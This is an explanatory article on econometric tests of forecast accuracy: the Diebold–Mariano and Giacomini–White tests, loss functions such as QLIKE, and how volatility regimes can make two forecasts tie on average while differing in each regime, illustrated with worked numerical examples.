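# Conditional predictive ability tests and regime-dependent forecast accuracy

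## What does a test of equal forecast accuracy compare?

A conditional predictive ability test is a statistical test of whether something known at the time of forecasting, such as whether markets are calm or turbulent, helps predict which of two forecasts of the same quantity will be closer to the outcome. The older and more common comparison is of average accuracy over a whole period. Two forecasts can be equally accurate on average even if one does better in quiet markets and the other in a crisis. Econometricians use the term "regime" for a state, such as high or low volatility, that groups periods together and may persist.

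The test in its present form comes from *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006). The paper separates the question of which forecast was more accurate on average from whether anyone can predict which will be more accurate at a future date. Both require a series of scores for the two forecasts.

### Scoring two forecasts

Forecasts A and B should be scored out of sample, meaning that each forecast uses only data from before the outcome. Researchers usually simulate such forecasts with historical data. Given 1,000 days, they might estimate each model on days 1 to 250 and forecast day 251, then re-estimate on days 2 to 251 and forecast day 252, and so on until they have 750 forecasts from each. This method is called a rolling window because it re-estimates the models at each date on a fixed number of the latest observations. A model's fit to its own estimation data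 is a poorer guide to forecast accuracy, because a researcher who tries enough specifications will find one that matches chance patterns in the sample.

A loss function then scores each forecast against the outcome, with higher scores for worse forecasts. Squared error and absolute error are the most familiar. A miss of 4 counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 1 under squared error, and four times as much under absolute error. The user chooses the loss function. In the working-paper version of their article, Giacomini and White (2003) also list a loss that depends only on whether the forecast got the direction of change right, and they allow economic criteria such as profits.

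Volatility forecasts bring a complication. Nobody observes the true variance of a day's returns, so researchers substitute a proxy, often the realised variance that they compute from price changes within the day. A noisy proxy can put the wrong forecast first. *Improving volatility forecasts of the Nikkei 225 stock index* (2025) follows the econometrician Andrew Patton in using squared error and a loss called QLIKE (short for quasi-likelihood). Both rank forecasts consistently as long as the proxy is right on average, given the information available beforehand. Patton also proved, as *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) recounts, that squared error is the only loss with this robustness that depends on the difference between variance and forecast, and QLIKE the only one that depends on their ratio. With r for the realised variance divided by the forecast,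 *A mixture autoregressive model based on Student's t-distribution* (2018) gives the formula as

QLIKE = r − log r − 1,

which is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other. Some papers, among them *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), use the logarithm of the forecast plus r instead. The two versions differ only by a term that depends on the outcome, so, as *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) points out, they give the same difference between two forecasts' losses.

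That difference is what the tests work with. The loss differential is A's loss minus B's loss for the same outcome, so a positive value means B did better. Here are five days of invented variance forecasts:

| Day | Realised variance | Forecast A | Forecast B | A's squared error | B's squared error | Loss differential, squared error | Loss differential, QLIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.07 |
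| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | +3 | +0.26 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −3 | +0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | +4 | +0.16 |
| Mean | | | | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 | +0.11 |

On day 4 the two loss functions rank the forecasts differently. A's forecast was half the realised variance and B's was double. B missed by more, so A wins on squared error. But QLIKE is higher for a forecast of half the outcome (0.31) than for one of twice the outcome (0.19), so B wins on QLIKE. A bank that fears underestimating risk might welcome this asymmetry, but *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* criticises it for favouring forecasts that are too high on average. The squared-error comparison is weak for a different reason. Its first four differentials sum to zero, so B's whole lead comes from day 5, and the influence of a few extreme days is a long-standing worry in volatility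 forecasting.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

A mean differential of +0.8 could reflect a real advantage for B or a few lucky days. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published what became the standard way to decide. Their null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data give grounds to reject it, is that the expected loss differential is zero. The test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/n),

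where d̄ is the mean differential, n the number of forecasts and V an estimate of the differential's variance. If the null is true and n is large, DM follows a standard normal distribution, and values beyond ±1.96 turn up about 5% of the time. In the table the variance of the squared-error differentials is 6.56, so DM = 0.8 / √(6.56/5) = 0.70, well short of the threshold. Five observations are far too few for the normal approximation, but the arithmetic would be the same with 750.

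This calculation treats each day as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Whatever favoured A today may last until tomorrow, and successive forecasts for several periods ahead cover overlapping periods. Researchers therefore often use a HAC variance estimator, which allows for changing variance and for correlation over time. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds the covariances between differentials one period apart, two periods apart and so on. According to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026), these covariances are typically positive in macroeconomic studies, which shrinks the statistic towards zero. Suppose neighbouring differentials have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further day. The long-run variance is then three times the ordinary one, and a DM statistic of 2.5 falls to 1.44.

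Covariances estimated from a short record can produce a negative variance, which is impossible. In the table, the covariance between neighbouring days is −4.97. Adding it twice, once for each direction in time, gives 6.56 − 9.94 = −3.38. The popular Newey–West estimator avoids this by giving less weight to longer gaps. If it includes only neighbouring days, it gives their covariance half weight, so V becomes 1.59 and DM rises to 1.42, twice the earlier figure from the same five days. No single remedy has become standard. The R package *ForeComp* (2026) offers at least eight versions of the test, which differ in the variance estimator and in the distribution used for critical values.

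Econometricians judge versions of the test by their size and power. Size is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true, and power is how often it rejects one that is false. A researcher picks a target size, say 10%, but the actual size can differ greatly. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, simulated forecasts eight periods ahead and applied the t-test with three common variance estimators. With only 20 forecasts, the tests rejected a true null in 27.0%, 21.6% and 32.2% of samples. With 80 forecasts, all three rates were close to 14%.

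Low power is easier to overlook, because a failure to reject can look like evidence that the forecasts are equally accurate. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with the naive forecast that tomorrow's level of the S&P 500 share index will equal today's. Over 966 trading days, the DM statistics were 1.35 and 1.15, which favoured the naive forecast but fell short of the critical value of 1.96. The paper sensibly attributes this to a lack of power and does not conclude that the forecasts are equally good. A test can also reject in favour of the worse forecast. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) calls this a "type III error" and counts a rejection towards power only when it favours the better forecast.

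### Three meanings of equal accuracy

Most forecasts come from models with estimated parameters, and the estimates are never exact. "Equal accuracy" can therefore mean at least three things, which McCracken (2020) compares in a paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*. Here β∗ denotes the parameter values that estimation would reach with unlimited data, β̂ₜ the estimates at date t, and d the loss differential.

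West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed the theory for a null hypothesis about the models at their true but unknown parameter values:

E[dₜ₊₁(β∗)] = 0.

β∗ is unknown, so a test of West's null has to use forecasts made with estimated parameters and allow for the estimation error. Clark and McCracken break the resulting variance into the variation of the losses, the variation due to estimation error, and the covariance between the two. Only the variation of the losses matters when the evaluation period is short relative to the estimation sample. The same is true when a researcher fits two models by least squares and compares their squared errors, if neither model is a special case of the other.

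The finite-sample null concerns the forecasts actually made, with their estimation errors left in:

E[dₜ₊₁(β̂ₜ)] = 0.

Like West's null, it is a statement about an average over all periods, and a test of either is an unconditional test. The conditional null that Giacomini and White proposed is stricter:

E[dₜ₊₁(β̂ₜ) ∣ Fₜ] = 0 at every date t.

Here Fₜ is the information set, everything known when the forecaster makes the forecasts. A conditional expectation is the average over all occasions with the same information. For instance, someone who knows only that volatility is high today would average the loss differential over days that follow high-volatility days. Under the conditional null, nothing in Fₜ, alone or in combination, gives any reason to expect A or B to do better next time. The Giacomini–White statistic tests this for a few variables that the researcher selects.

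The conditional null implies the finite-sample null, since an average of zeros is zero, but the reverse does not hold. West's null leaves out the estimation error that the other two include, so it neither implies them nor follows from them.

### Why the comparison is between methods

Giacomini and White keep estimation error in the hypothesis because they want to compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a model, its estimation procedure and its estimation window. Their leading case compares a correct model with many parameters to a smaller, misspecified model. At β∗ the correct model has the lower expected squared error, so West's test will tend to select it. In practice, however, forecasters must estimate its many parameters from limited data, and imprecise estimates can reduce accuracy more than the smaller model's misspecification does.

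For example, suppose the outcomes are independent draws with mean 0.2 and variance 1. Forecast A is the average of the last m outcomes. Its model is correct and has one parameter, the mean. Forecast B is always zero, which is wrong but needs no estimation. B's expected squared error is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04. A's would be 1 if the mean were known, but estimating the mean raises it to 1 + 1/m. A's expected loss is therefore 1.01 with a window of 100, which is lower than B's, and 1.10 with a window of 10, which is higher. West's null is false in A's favour for both windows, even though which forecast is more accurate depends on the window.

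With a window of 25, both methods have an expected loss of 1.04 overall, so the finite-sample null is true. The conditional null is false because the average of the last 25 outcomes, which is in the information set, predicts which forecast will do better. When that average is 0.5, A's expected loss is 1 + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 1.09, which is 0.05 more than B's. When it is 0.2, A's expected loss is 1.00, which is 0.04 less than B's.

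Models like these, where one is a special case of the other, are called nested, and the difference between the hypotheses is clearest for them. If the true mean were zero, A and B would coincide at β∗, and West's null would hold however many superfluous parameters A had. Giacomini and White consider that result misleading for anyone who has to choose a forecast. Clark and McCracken note the opposite mismatch, where a test at the level of β∗ can reject equality in favour of the larger model even when the smaller one had the lower mean squared error in the sample.

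Giacomini and White grant that West's null suits a researcher who wants to know which model better approximates the process behind the data. But they cite an objection from Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian to using out-of-sample tests for that purpose. If the target is the true parameter values and the process is stable, holding data back for out-of-sample forecasts wastes information, and a test on the full sample has more power. The case for out-of-sample comparison is stronger when the aim is to choose a forecast for a future date.

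Giacomini and White's test compares forecasting methods, and its theory requires the estimation window to stay finite as the number of forecasts grows, because otherwise the estimation error would vanish. This rules out the common practice of re-estimating on all past data at each date, a restriction that Clark and McCracken call the approach's primary weakness. Because the window is part of the method, a finding that B beats A with a 250-day window does not carry over to the same two models with a 1,000-day window.

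## How can two forecasts tie on average and differ in every regime?

Every day in a sample belongs to one regime or another, so the average loss differential is a weighted average of the regime averages. Let S = 1 on days that follow a signal of high volatility and S = 0 on calm days, and let p be the probability that S = 1. Then

E[d] = p · E[d ∣ S = 1] + (1 − p) · E[d ∣ S = 0].

The same identity holds exactly in any sample, with the observed share of high-volatility days in place of p. An unconditional test concerns only the left-hand side, which is zero if both regime means are zero, but also if they have opposite signs and cancel after weighting. When p = 0.2, calm days are four times as common as high-volatility days, so an advantage for A on calm days cancels an advantage for B that is four times as large on high-volatility days. Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior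 Predictive Ability*, call this the "blind spot" of unconditional tests.

### Cancellation

Suppose A and B each produce forecasts for 500 days, 100 with high volatility and 400 calm. The mean loss differential is +0.40 in high volatility, where B does better, and −0.10 in calm markets, where A does. Within each regime the differentials have a standard deviation of 1 and no serial correlation. (Real squared-error differentials usually vary more on turbulent days, but equal spreads keep the arithmetic simple.) The overall mean is

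(100 × 0.40 − 400 × 0.10) / 500 = (40 − 40) / 500 = 0.

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is therefore also zero, whatever the variance estimator. But chance is a poor explanation for the differences within the regimes. B leads by four standard errors in high volatility, and A leads by two in calm markets.

More data would not help a test of the average. If the true regime means are +0.40 and −0.10 and p is exactly 0.2, the average has an expected value of zero, though it will differ slightly from zero in any fresh sample. A correctly sized test at the 5% level then rejects in about 5% of samples of 500 days. The rejection rate is the same with 50,000 days, even though B's lead in high volatility would then be about 40 standard errors from zero.

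Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, simulated this situation. Their loss differential is c(S − p) plus noise, which averages zero for any c. With c = 0.5 and p = 0.2, it gives the regime means of the running example, +0.40 and −0.10. Their detailed results are for a companion design that replaces S − p with a continuous, mean-zero predictor, but they describe the two designs' results as highly similar. They drew 5,000 samples at each of eight lengths from 50 to 400. The rejection rates of the unconditional tests stayed flat, at around 5% by their account, while those of their conditional tests rose towards 100%. The flatness is more informative than the 5% level, because the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test rejects a true null in roughly 10% of samples in their tables.

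Cancellation can also hide differences among many forecasts. In *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, Bauer and Kazak (2025) simulated ten methods that had equal average losses but ranked in opposite orders in two states. A procedure that eliminates methods with significantly higher average losses rarely eliminated any. When Bauer and Kazak applied it to each state separately, it eliminated more methods as the differences or the sample grew.

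Another of their simulations closely resembles the running example, but with the two forecasts swapped and noisier losses. Each sample has 500 periods. The mean differential is −0.4 in the rare state, which has probability 0.2, and +0.1 in the common state. A t-test on the rare state alone rejected equal accuracy in 51.7% of samples, and a t-test on the common state alone did so in 16.8%. Splitting the sample can therefore detect differences that cancel out in the overall average, but far from reliably at this sample size.

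Averaging across regimes can also hide bias in a single forecast. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examined US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both sets of forecasts were too low in the 1970s and too high for two decades after 1980. A standard test for systematic errors over the whole period found no evidence of bias, with p-values of 0.81 and 0.80, because the early errors offset the later ones.

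### Dilution

Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a partial version is enough to defeat a test. Change the calm mean in the running example from −0.10 to −0.05. The average becomes

0.2 × 0.40 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

The variance of the differentials is now 1 within regimes plus 0.03 for the gap between the regime means. The t-statistic is 0.04 / √(1.03/500), or about 0.9. A longer sample now helps, but the expected t-statistic would reach 1.96 only after about 2,500 days, roughly ten years of trading. The test would then favour B, even though A has the lower expected loss on four days out of five.

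A test over all days can miss a gain in one regime even if no other regime offsets it. Suppose A and B are equally accurate in calm markets and B still leads by 0.40 in high volatility. On the 100 high-volatility days alone, the t-statistic is 4.0. Over all 500 days, the mean is 0.08 and the t-statistic is 1.8, below the usual threshold, because the 400 calm days add noise but no difference in accuracy. In general, the t-statistic over all days is about √p times the t-statistic within the regime, where p is the share of days in that regime. If the regime occurs one day in twenty, the t-statistic falls by more than three quarters.

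Persistent regimes also make the Diebold–Mariano test less reliable. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2025), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, prove that if the mean loss differential varies over time, the test's size tends to zero as the sample grows. The test can also lose power against small differences. Both problems arise because the variance estimate is inflated. During a long turbulent spell, neighbouring differentials tend to lie on the same side of the overall average, and a HAC estimator treats this as serial correlation.

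In the example with a calm mean of −0.05, suppose the 100 high-volatility days form one unbroken spell in the middle of the sample. A Newey–West estimator with twenty lags would then raise the estimated variance from 1.03 to about 1.6 and lower the t-statistic from 0.9 to 0.7. The effect is modest because the regime means are close together relative to the daily noise, but it grows with the gap between the means and with the number of lags.

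### Dependence on the mix of regimes

If w is the share of high-volatility days in a sample, the average differential in the original example is

0.40w − 0.10(1 − w) = 0.50w − 0.10.

The tie exists only at w = 0.2. The table keeps the two regime means fixed and changes only the number of high-volatility days:

| High-volatility days out of 500 | Mean loss differential | t-statistic | Lower average loss |
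|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −2.2 | A |
| 50 | −0.05 | −1.1 | A |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 200 | +0.10 | +2.2 | B |

A researcher with an entirely calm sample would find A significantly better, and one whose sample was 40% turbulent would find B significantly better, even if both used the same forecasting methods, loss function and test. Neither would have made a mistake, because each average describes a different mixture of conditions.

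Rossi compared two monthly forecasts of the pound–dollar exchange rate, using data from 1973 onwards. One was the random walk, which predicts no change. The other used uncovered interest parity, the theory that the difference between two countries' interest rates predicts how their exchange rate will move. The forecasts' mean squared errors were almost equal, 0.0245 for the random walk and 0.0249 for interest parity, and standard tests found no significant difference. But a test on rolling subsamples showed that interest parity predicted better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. Rossi attributes the standard tests' result to this reversal.

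This case is weaker than the running example because the period when interest parity did well could be identified only afterwards, whereas S is known when the forecasts are made. Rossi also warns that searching through many predictors can turn up a chance relation that looks like a temporary one. A reversal over time is a reason to look for a regime that explains it, but someone still has to find a variable that would have signalled the change in advance.

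### Why the better forecast might change with the regime

The signs in the running example are what one might expect if A adapts slowly and B adapts quickly. Rossi explains that including older data reduces a forecast's variance but can increase its bias after a structural break. A slow method therefore benefits from averaging while conditions are stable, and a fast one benefits just after they change.

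Suppose A is the average of the last 100 outcomes and B the average of the last 10. The outcomes fluctuate around some level with a variance of 1. While the level is stable, estimation error adds 1/100 to A's expected squared error and 1/10 to B's, so A leads by 0.09. Now let the level jump by 1. After k days at the new level, A's window still contains 100 − k old observations, which bias its forecast by (100 − k)/100. B's bias is (10 − k)/10 and disappears after ten days. Adding the squared bias to the estimation error gives the following:

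| Days observed since the jump | A's excess loss | B's excess loss | Expected loss differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.35 | +0.56 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | +0.72 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.10 | +0.27 |
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 100 or more | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.09 |

B leads from one day after the jump until day 70. Over a long period, A's small advantage on many stable days could offset B's large advantage on a few unsettled ones, as in the running example.

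The mechanism makes the asymmetry plausible but does not guarantee it. A recent change in level favours B, and high volatility is only a rough sign of such a change. A eventually catches up if volatility rises and stays high, and B also adapts faster when volatility suddenly falls. Turbulent periods also tend to have noisier data, which hurts B because its window is shorter. With a noise variance of 10 instead of 1, the same jump would never put B ahead.

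Regimes can also matter because the distribution of shocks differs between them. Bauer and Kazak describe a risk manager choosing between two versions of GARCH, a standard model in which volatility depends on its own past and on recent returns. One version assumes that shocks follow a normal distribution, and the other assumes a distribution with fatter tails. If shocks are normal in ordinary times and fat-tailed in crises, each version is wrong in one of the two states, so the version that is better on average will produce the worse forecasts in one of them.

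Relative accuracy can change even when the models and the economic relation stay the same. In one of Rossi's examples, a forecast that uses a predictor with a known, constant coefficient β is compared with a simple average of past outcomes. The first forecast's advantage increases with β² times the predictor's current variance, so it shrinks when the predictor becomes less volatile. The advantage never reverses, so averaging across regimes dilutes it but doesn't cancel it. Rossi concludes that testing a model's parameters for breaks is a poor substitute for examining its forecast losses.

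### When the average is the right question

Some forecasters have to use one method in all conditions, perhaps because a firm has built a single model into its systems or a regulator requires the same procedure every day. If two methods have the same average loss, such a forecaster has no reason to prefer either on expected loss. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat equal average accuracy as a hypothesis worth testing, even when the mean loss differential varies over time. Comparing averages is also the practical choice if nobody can identify the regime until after the forecasts are due.

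Ranking methods by past performance makes sense if the past is indicative of the future, as Smetanina (2018) notes in *Forecast Evaluation Tests*, and tests of the average can mislead when relative performance changes. If only the frequency of the regimes is likely to change, the weighting identity can be used to adjust the average. A bank that expects high volatility on 30% of future days can put w = 0.3 into the formula for the running example, which gives 0.50 × 0.3 − 0.10 = +0.05. B is then the better single choice, although the historical averages were equal. The calculation assumes that the regime means will stay the same, and the mean for the rare regime is the less certain of the two because it is estimated from only 100 days.

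## How does the Giacomini–White test work?

When forecasters can observe the volatility regime in advance, researchers can test directly whether the regime predicts the loss differential. The Giacomini–White test multiplies each loss differential by variables known at forecast time, averages the products and measures how far the averages are from zero.

### The null hypothesis

For forecasts one period ahead, the conditional null is

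E[dₜ₊₁ ∣ Fₜ] = 0 at every date t.

Because Fₜ contains all past loss differentials, the loss differential is a martingale difference sequence under the null, meaning that its expected next value is zero given all past information. Winnings from successive bets on a fair coin are another example, even if the gambler sets each stake according to earlier results.

As with the gambler's stakes, the variance of the loss differential may change over time, even predictably. But there can be no serial correlation. At date t the value of dₜ is already known, so

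E[dₜ dₜ₊₁] = E[dₜ · E[dₜ₊₁ ∣ Fₜ]] = 0,

and the same holds for longer gaps. The one-step test can therefore do without the HAC estimator that the Diebold–Mariano test often needs.

Zhu and Timmermann (2020) point out in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* that the published 2006 article also allows an information set smaller than Fₜ. The full set is the leading case. If a smaller set leaves out past loss differentials, the null no longer rules out serial correlation, and the simple variance formula is no longer justified.

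Volatility forecasts raise the question of whether a proxy for the outcome changes the hypothesis. If a and b are the two forecasts and y is the outcome, the squared-error differential is

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = a² − b² − 2y(a − b).

Only y is unknown at forecast time, and it enters the differential linearly. Replacing it with a proxy that has the same conditional mean therefore leaves the differential's conditional expectation unchanged. The same is true of QLIKE. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that only the Bregman family of loss functions, which excludes absolute error, has this property. In their simulations, tests using other losses could have the wrong size, and larger samples made the problem worse. With a Bregman loss, a more precise proxy increases the power of the test.

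### The test function and the statistic

Fₜ contains far more variables than any test can examine. The researcher therefore selects q of them and stacks them in a vector hₜ, the test function. Under the null, each has a zero average product with the next loss differential:

E[hₜ dₜ₊₁] = E[hₜ · E[dₜ₊₁ ∣ Fₜ]] = 0.

The null follows only if the products average zero for every possible choice of h. When the null is false, the conditional expectation of the differential is one h that would reveal it, because its average product with the differential equals its own average square, which is positive. But this expectation is unknown, so in practice the test covers only the variables the researcher chooses.

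The test function usually includes the constant 1, which leaves the loss differential unchanged when the two are multiplied. For the other elements, Giacomini and White suggest measures of past relative performance, or business-cycle indicators if one method might do better in booms and the other in recessions. Their simulations and their application to US macroeconomic forecasts use hₜ = (1, dₜ), a constant and the latest loss differential.

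Let Zₜ₊₁ = hₜdₜ₊₁ be the vector of products, Z̄ its average over n forecasts and Ω̂ the average of ZZ′, a q × q matrix that estimates the variances and covariances of the products. The test statistic is

T = n · Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄.

T is a Wald statistic, which measures the squared distance of several sample averages from zero, scaled by their estimated variances and covariances. With a single element, T is n times the square of the mean product, divided by the mean of the squared products. This is a squared t-statistic with the variance calculated around zero instead of the sample mean. With several elements, the inverse matrix puts the products on a common scale and prevents two elements with nearly the same information from counting twice. T doesn't depend on units, so it is the same whether a researcher enters the VIX, an index of stock-market volatility implied by option prices, in percent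 or as a decimal.

If the null is true and n is large, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of q squared independent standard normal variables. A test at the 5% level rejects the null when T exceeds 3.84 for q = 1, 5.99 for q = 2 or 7.81 for q = 3.

A large T doesn't show which forecast is more accurate, because squaring removes the signs. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) recommends two one-sided p-values, as for the Diebold–Mariano test. When h has more than one element, this requires an additional rule for deciding which forecast a rejection favours, and the favoured forecast may differ from one state to another.

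### A worked example

The squared-error differentials for the five invented days in the first section's table were +1, −1, +3, −3 and +4. With hₜ = (1, dₜ), the first day supplies only a value for the test function, which leaves four observations:

| Day of forecast | Known differential dₜ | Next differential dₜ₊₁ | Product with 1 | Product with dₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
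| 2 | −1 | +3 | +3 | −3 |
| 3 | +3 | −3 | −3 | −9 |
| 4 | −3 | +4 | +4 | −12 |
| Mean | | | +0.75 | −6.25 |

The mean squares of the two products are 8.75 and 58.75, and the mean of their cross-product is −7.25. Putting these into the formula gives

T = 4 × (0.75² × 58.75 − 2 × 0.75 × 6.25 × 7.25 + 6.25² × 8.75) / (8.75 × 58.75 − 7.25²) = 2.66.

The second mean is negative because the more accurate forecast one day was always the less accurate one the next. Despite this perfect alternation, T is well below 5.99, the 5% critical value when h has two elements. T can never exceed the number of observations, so the test cannot reject at that level with fewer than six observations.

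### Computing the test by regression

The reason for that ceiling is that T is also n times an R². Regress the number 1 on the products, with no intercept, and take the uncentred R², which measures fit relative to zero instead of relative to the mean. (The ordinary R² is undefined here, since the dependent variable never varies.) If Z is the matrix of products and ι a column of ones, then Z′ι = nZ̄ and Z′Z = nΩ̂, so

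R² = ι′Z(Z′Z)⁻¹Z′ι / n = Z̄′ Ω̂⁻¹ Z̄.

Multiplying by n gives T exactly. In the example R² is 0.665.

Giacomini and White give another version, which regresses the loss differential on the test function h and again multiplies the uncentred R² by n. It is easier to interpret because the coefficients show how the expected differential changes with h. In the example, the coefficients are 0.75 for the constant and −1.25 for the previous differential. The R² is 0.957, which gives a statistic of 3.83, compared with 2.66 for the earlier version.

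The two versions agree in large samples only if the variance of the loss differential, given Fₜ, is constant. The general formula estimates the average of d²hh′. The regression on h replaces this with the average of d² times the average of hh′, which is valid only if the size of the differential is unrelated to h. In the example, the average of dₜ₊₁² is 8.75 and the average of dₜ² is 5. Their product is 43.75, but the general formula uses 58.75 because the largest differentials were consecutive. The regression on h therefore understates the variance here, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

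Giacomini and White expect this version to be the more accurate one in finite samples when constant variance is a reasonable assumption. It rarely is when h includes a lagged loss differential. In McCracken's simulations, the differential is twice the product of a new shock and a rolling average. The average moves slowly, so large differentials follow large ones. Tests at the 5% level that did not account for this rejected a true null in 16% to 19% of samples, even with 1,000 forecasts. The same problem arises with volatility regimes whenever losses vary more in turbulent markets.

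Applied papers often present the test as a regression. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* regresses the differential on a constant and its own lags, and *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) writes the null as β = 0. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which compares estimates of Singapore's current GDP growth, applies a Wald test to all the coefficients, including the intercept. The intercept belongs in the test because if A's expected loss exceeded B's by the same amount in every state, all the slopes would be zero but the conditional null would be false.

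A regression can also allow for changing variance if the Wald test uses a heteroskedasticity-robust covariance matrix. The resulting statistic differs from T only because it uses the regression's residuals where Ω̂ uses the differentials. Under the null, this difference disappears in large samples.

### The assumptions behind the chi-squared limit

The limit theorem for T holds under four conditions.

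The test assumes a bounded estimation window, so each forecast depends on at most the m latest observations. The window may vary in length up to that maximum, and recent observations may get more weight.

The theorem also requires the data and the test function to be "mixing", which means that events far apart in time are almost independent. A common measure of dependence is the largest gap, over all pairs of events separated by k periods, between the probability that both occur and the product of their separate probabilities. This gap must shrink faster than k to the power −r/(r − 1), for some r greater than 1. The distribution of the data may change over time, so the theorem covers series with shifting means or variances. It excludes random walks, whose shocks never fade, although their period-to-period changes may qualify.

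The products must also have slightly more than 2r finite moments. With more finite moments, dependence may fade more slowly. If r = 2, the products need just over four moments, and the gap must shrink faster than 1/k². Even the minimum of just over two moments can be hard to meet for volatility forecasts. If the forecasts are averages of past squared returns, the differential under squared error contains fourth powers of returns, so returns must have more than eight finite moments, which fat-tailed returns may not have. Under QLIKE, just over four moments of returns are enough if the forecasts stay away from zero and h is a constant.

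Finally, the variance matrix of the products must be non-singular. It is singular if one element of h duplicates another, or if A and B always make the same forecast, so that every loss differential is zero.

The last condition explains why earlier tests had trouble with nested models. In the example where B always forecasts zero and A is the average of the last m outcomes, the variance of the loss differential is 4/m + 2/m² if outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. This variance is 0.163 for a window of 25 and 0.004 for a window of 1,000, and it tends to zero as m grows. In the limit, A and B are the same forecast, and a t-statistic would divide zero by zero. A bounded window preserves A's estimation error, which keeps the variance above zero, so the same theorem covers nested and non-nested models.

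With a bounded window, the estimation method also matters little to the theory. West's approach has to account for how errors in the estimated parameters affect the average loss, an effect that depends on the estimator. Giacomini and White's approach requires only that the forecasts be a function of the last m observations, so it allows Bayesian and non-parametric methods. Zhu and Timmermann's description of the set-up also includes machine learning. The forecasts can be intervals, probabilities or whole distributions, if a loss function can score them.

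The theorem excludes expanding windows partly because estimation error vanishes under them, and partly because each loss differential then depends on an ever-longer stretch of the past, while the proof relies on a result about functions of a fixed number of observations. The exclusion affects much applied work. In a discussion of McCracken's research, Minchul Shin (2019) surveyed 50 recent articles in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Of the 20 that reported Diebold–Mariano-type statistics, 11 used expanding windows, eight used rolling windows and one used a fixed window. According to McCracken (2019), Allan Timmermann and Yinchu Zhu later developed theory for the same conditional null with expanding windows.

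### Why the limit is chi-squared

The proof combines the martingale property with standard limit theorems. Under the null, each product hₜdₜ₊₁ has a conditional expectation of zero, because hₜ is known at date t. The vector of products is therefore also a martingale difference sequence. Its values are uncorrelated over time, so the variance of √n·Z̄ is the average variance of the individual products.

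Ω̂ estimates this variance consistently if the squares and cross-products of the products have enough finite moments. Each forecast uses at most m past observations, so each product is a function of a fixed number of mixing variables and is itself mixing. A law of large numbers then applies to the squares and cross-products.

The mean products can be standardised because their variance is non-singular. A central limit theorem for martingale differences shows that every fixed weighted sum of the standardised mean products approaches a normal distribution, so the vector they form approaches q independent standard normal variables. T is the squared length of this vector and therefore has a chi-squared limit with q degrees of freedom.

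If instead the expected mean product stays away from zero, Z̄ does not shrink toward zero as n grows, so T increases roughly in proportion to n and the probability of rejection tends to one.

### Forecasts several periods ahead

For forecasts made τ periods ahead, the null hypothesis is that the loss differential at t + τ has an expected value of zero given Fₜ, but successive differentials can now be correlated. For example, five-day forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday share four days of shocks, and neither outcome is known on Tuesday.

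The overlap is limited. Once two loss differentials are τ or more periods apart, the earlier one is known before the later forecasts are made, so the argument for zero correlation applies again. Giacomini and White therefore replace Ω̂ with a HAC estimator that adds covariances only up to τ − 1 periods:

Ω̃ = Γ₀ + Σ wⱼ(Γⱼ + Γⱼ′), summed over j = 1, …, τ − 1.

Here Γⱼ is the average product of Zₜ₊τ and Z′ₜ₊τ₋ⱼ, and the weights wⱼ must approach 1 as n grows. The rest of the test is unchanged, including the chi-squared critical values, and the conditions on dependence and moments are essentially the same. The two R² shortcuts apply only to one-step forecasts. If h contains the latest known loss differential, the evaluation sample loses τ observations, because that differential belongs to forecasts made τ periods earlier.

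The weights can change the verdict. Suppose that τ = 3, h = 1, and the loss differentials have correlations of 2/3 at one period and 1/3 at two, as sums of three overlapping shocks do. The long-run variance is

1 + 2 × (2/3 + 1/3) = 3

times the ordinary variance. A Newey–West estimator with two lags gives these correlations weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which yields only 1 + 2 × (4/9 + 1/9) = 2.11. T is then about 42% too large, and a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about 10% of the time, however long the sample. To avoid this, the number of lags in the Newey–West estimator has to grow with the sample, so that the weights approach 1.

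Shin recommends giving full weight to every covariance up to lag τ − 1 and none to those at longer lags, which he describes as Giacomini and White's original rule. This weighting removes the bias in the example, but equal weights can produce a variance matrix that is not positive definite, the matrix counterpart of a negative variance.

### What the test cannot detect

A test function can miss predictability even when it contains the right variable. Let x be a standardised change in interest rates, independent over time and normally distributed, and let the expected loss differential be 0.5(x² − 1). B then does better after large moves in either direction, and A does better after small ones. With h = (1, x), both mean products have an expected value of zero:

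E[d] = 0.5(1 − 1) = 0 and E[xd] = 0.5(E[x³] − E[x]) = 0.

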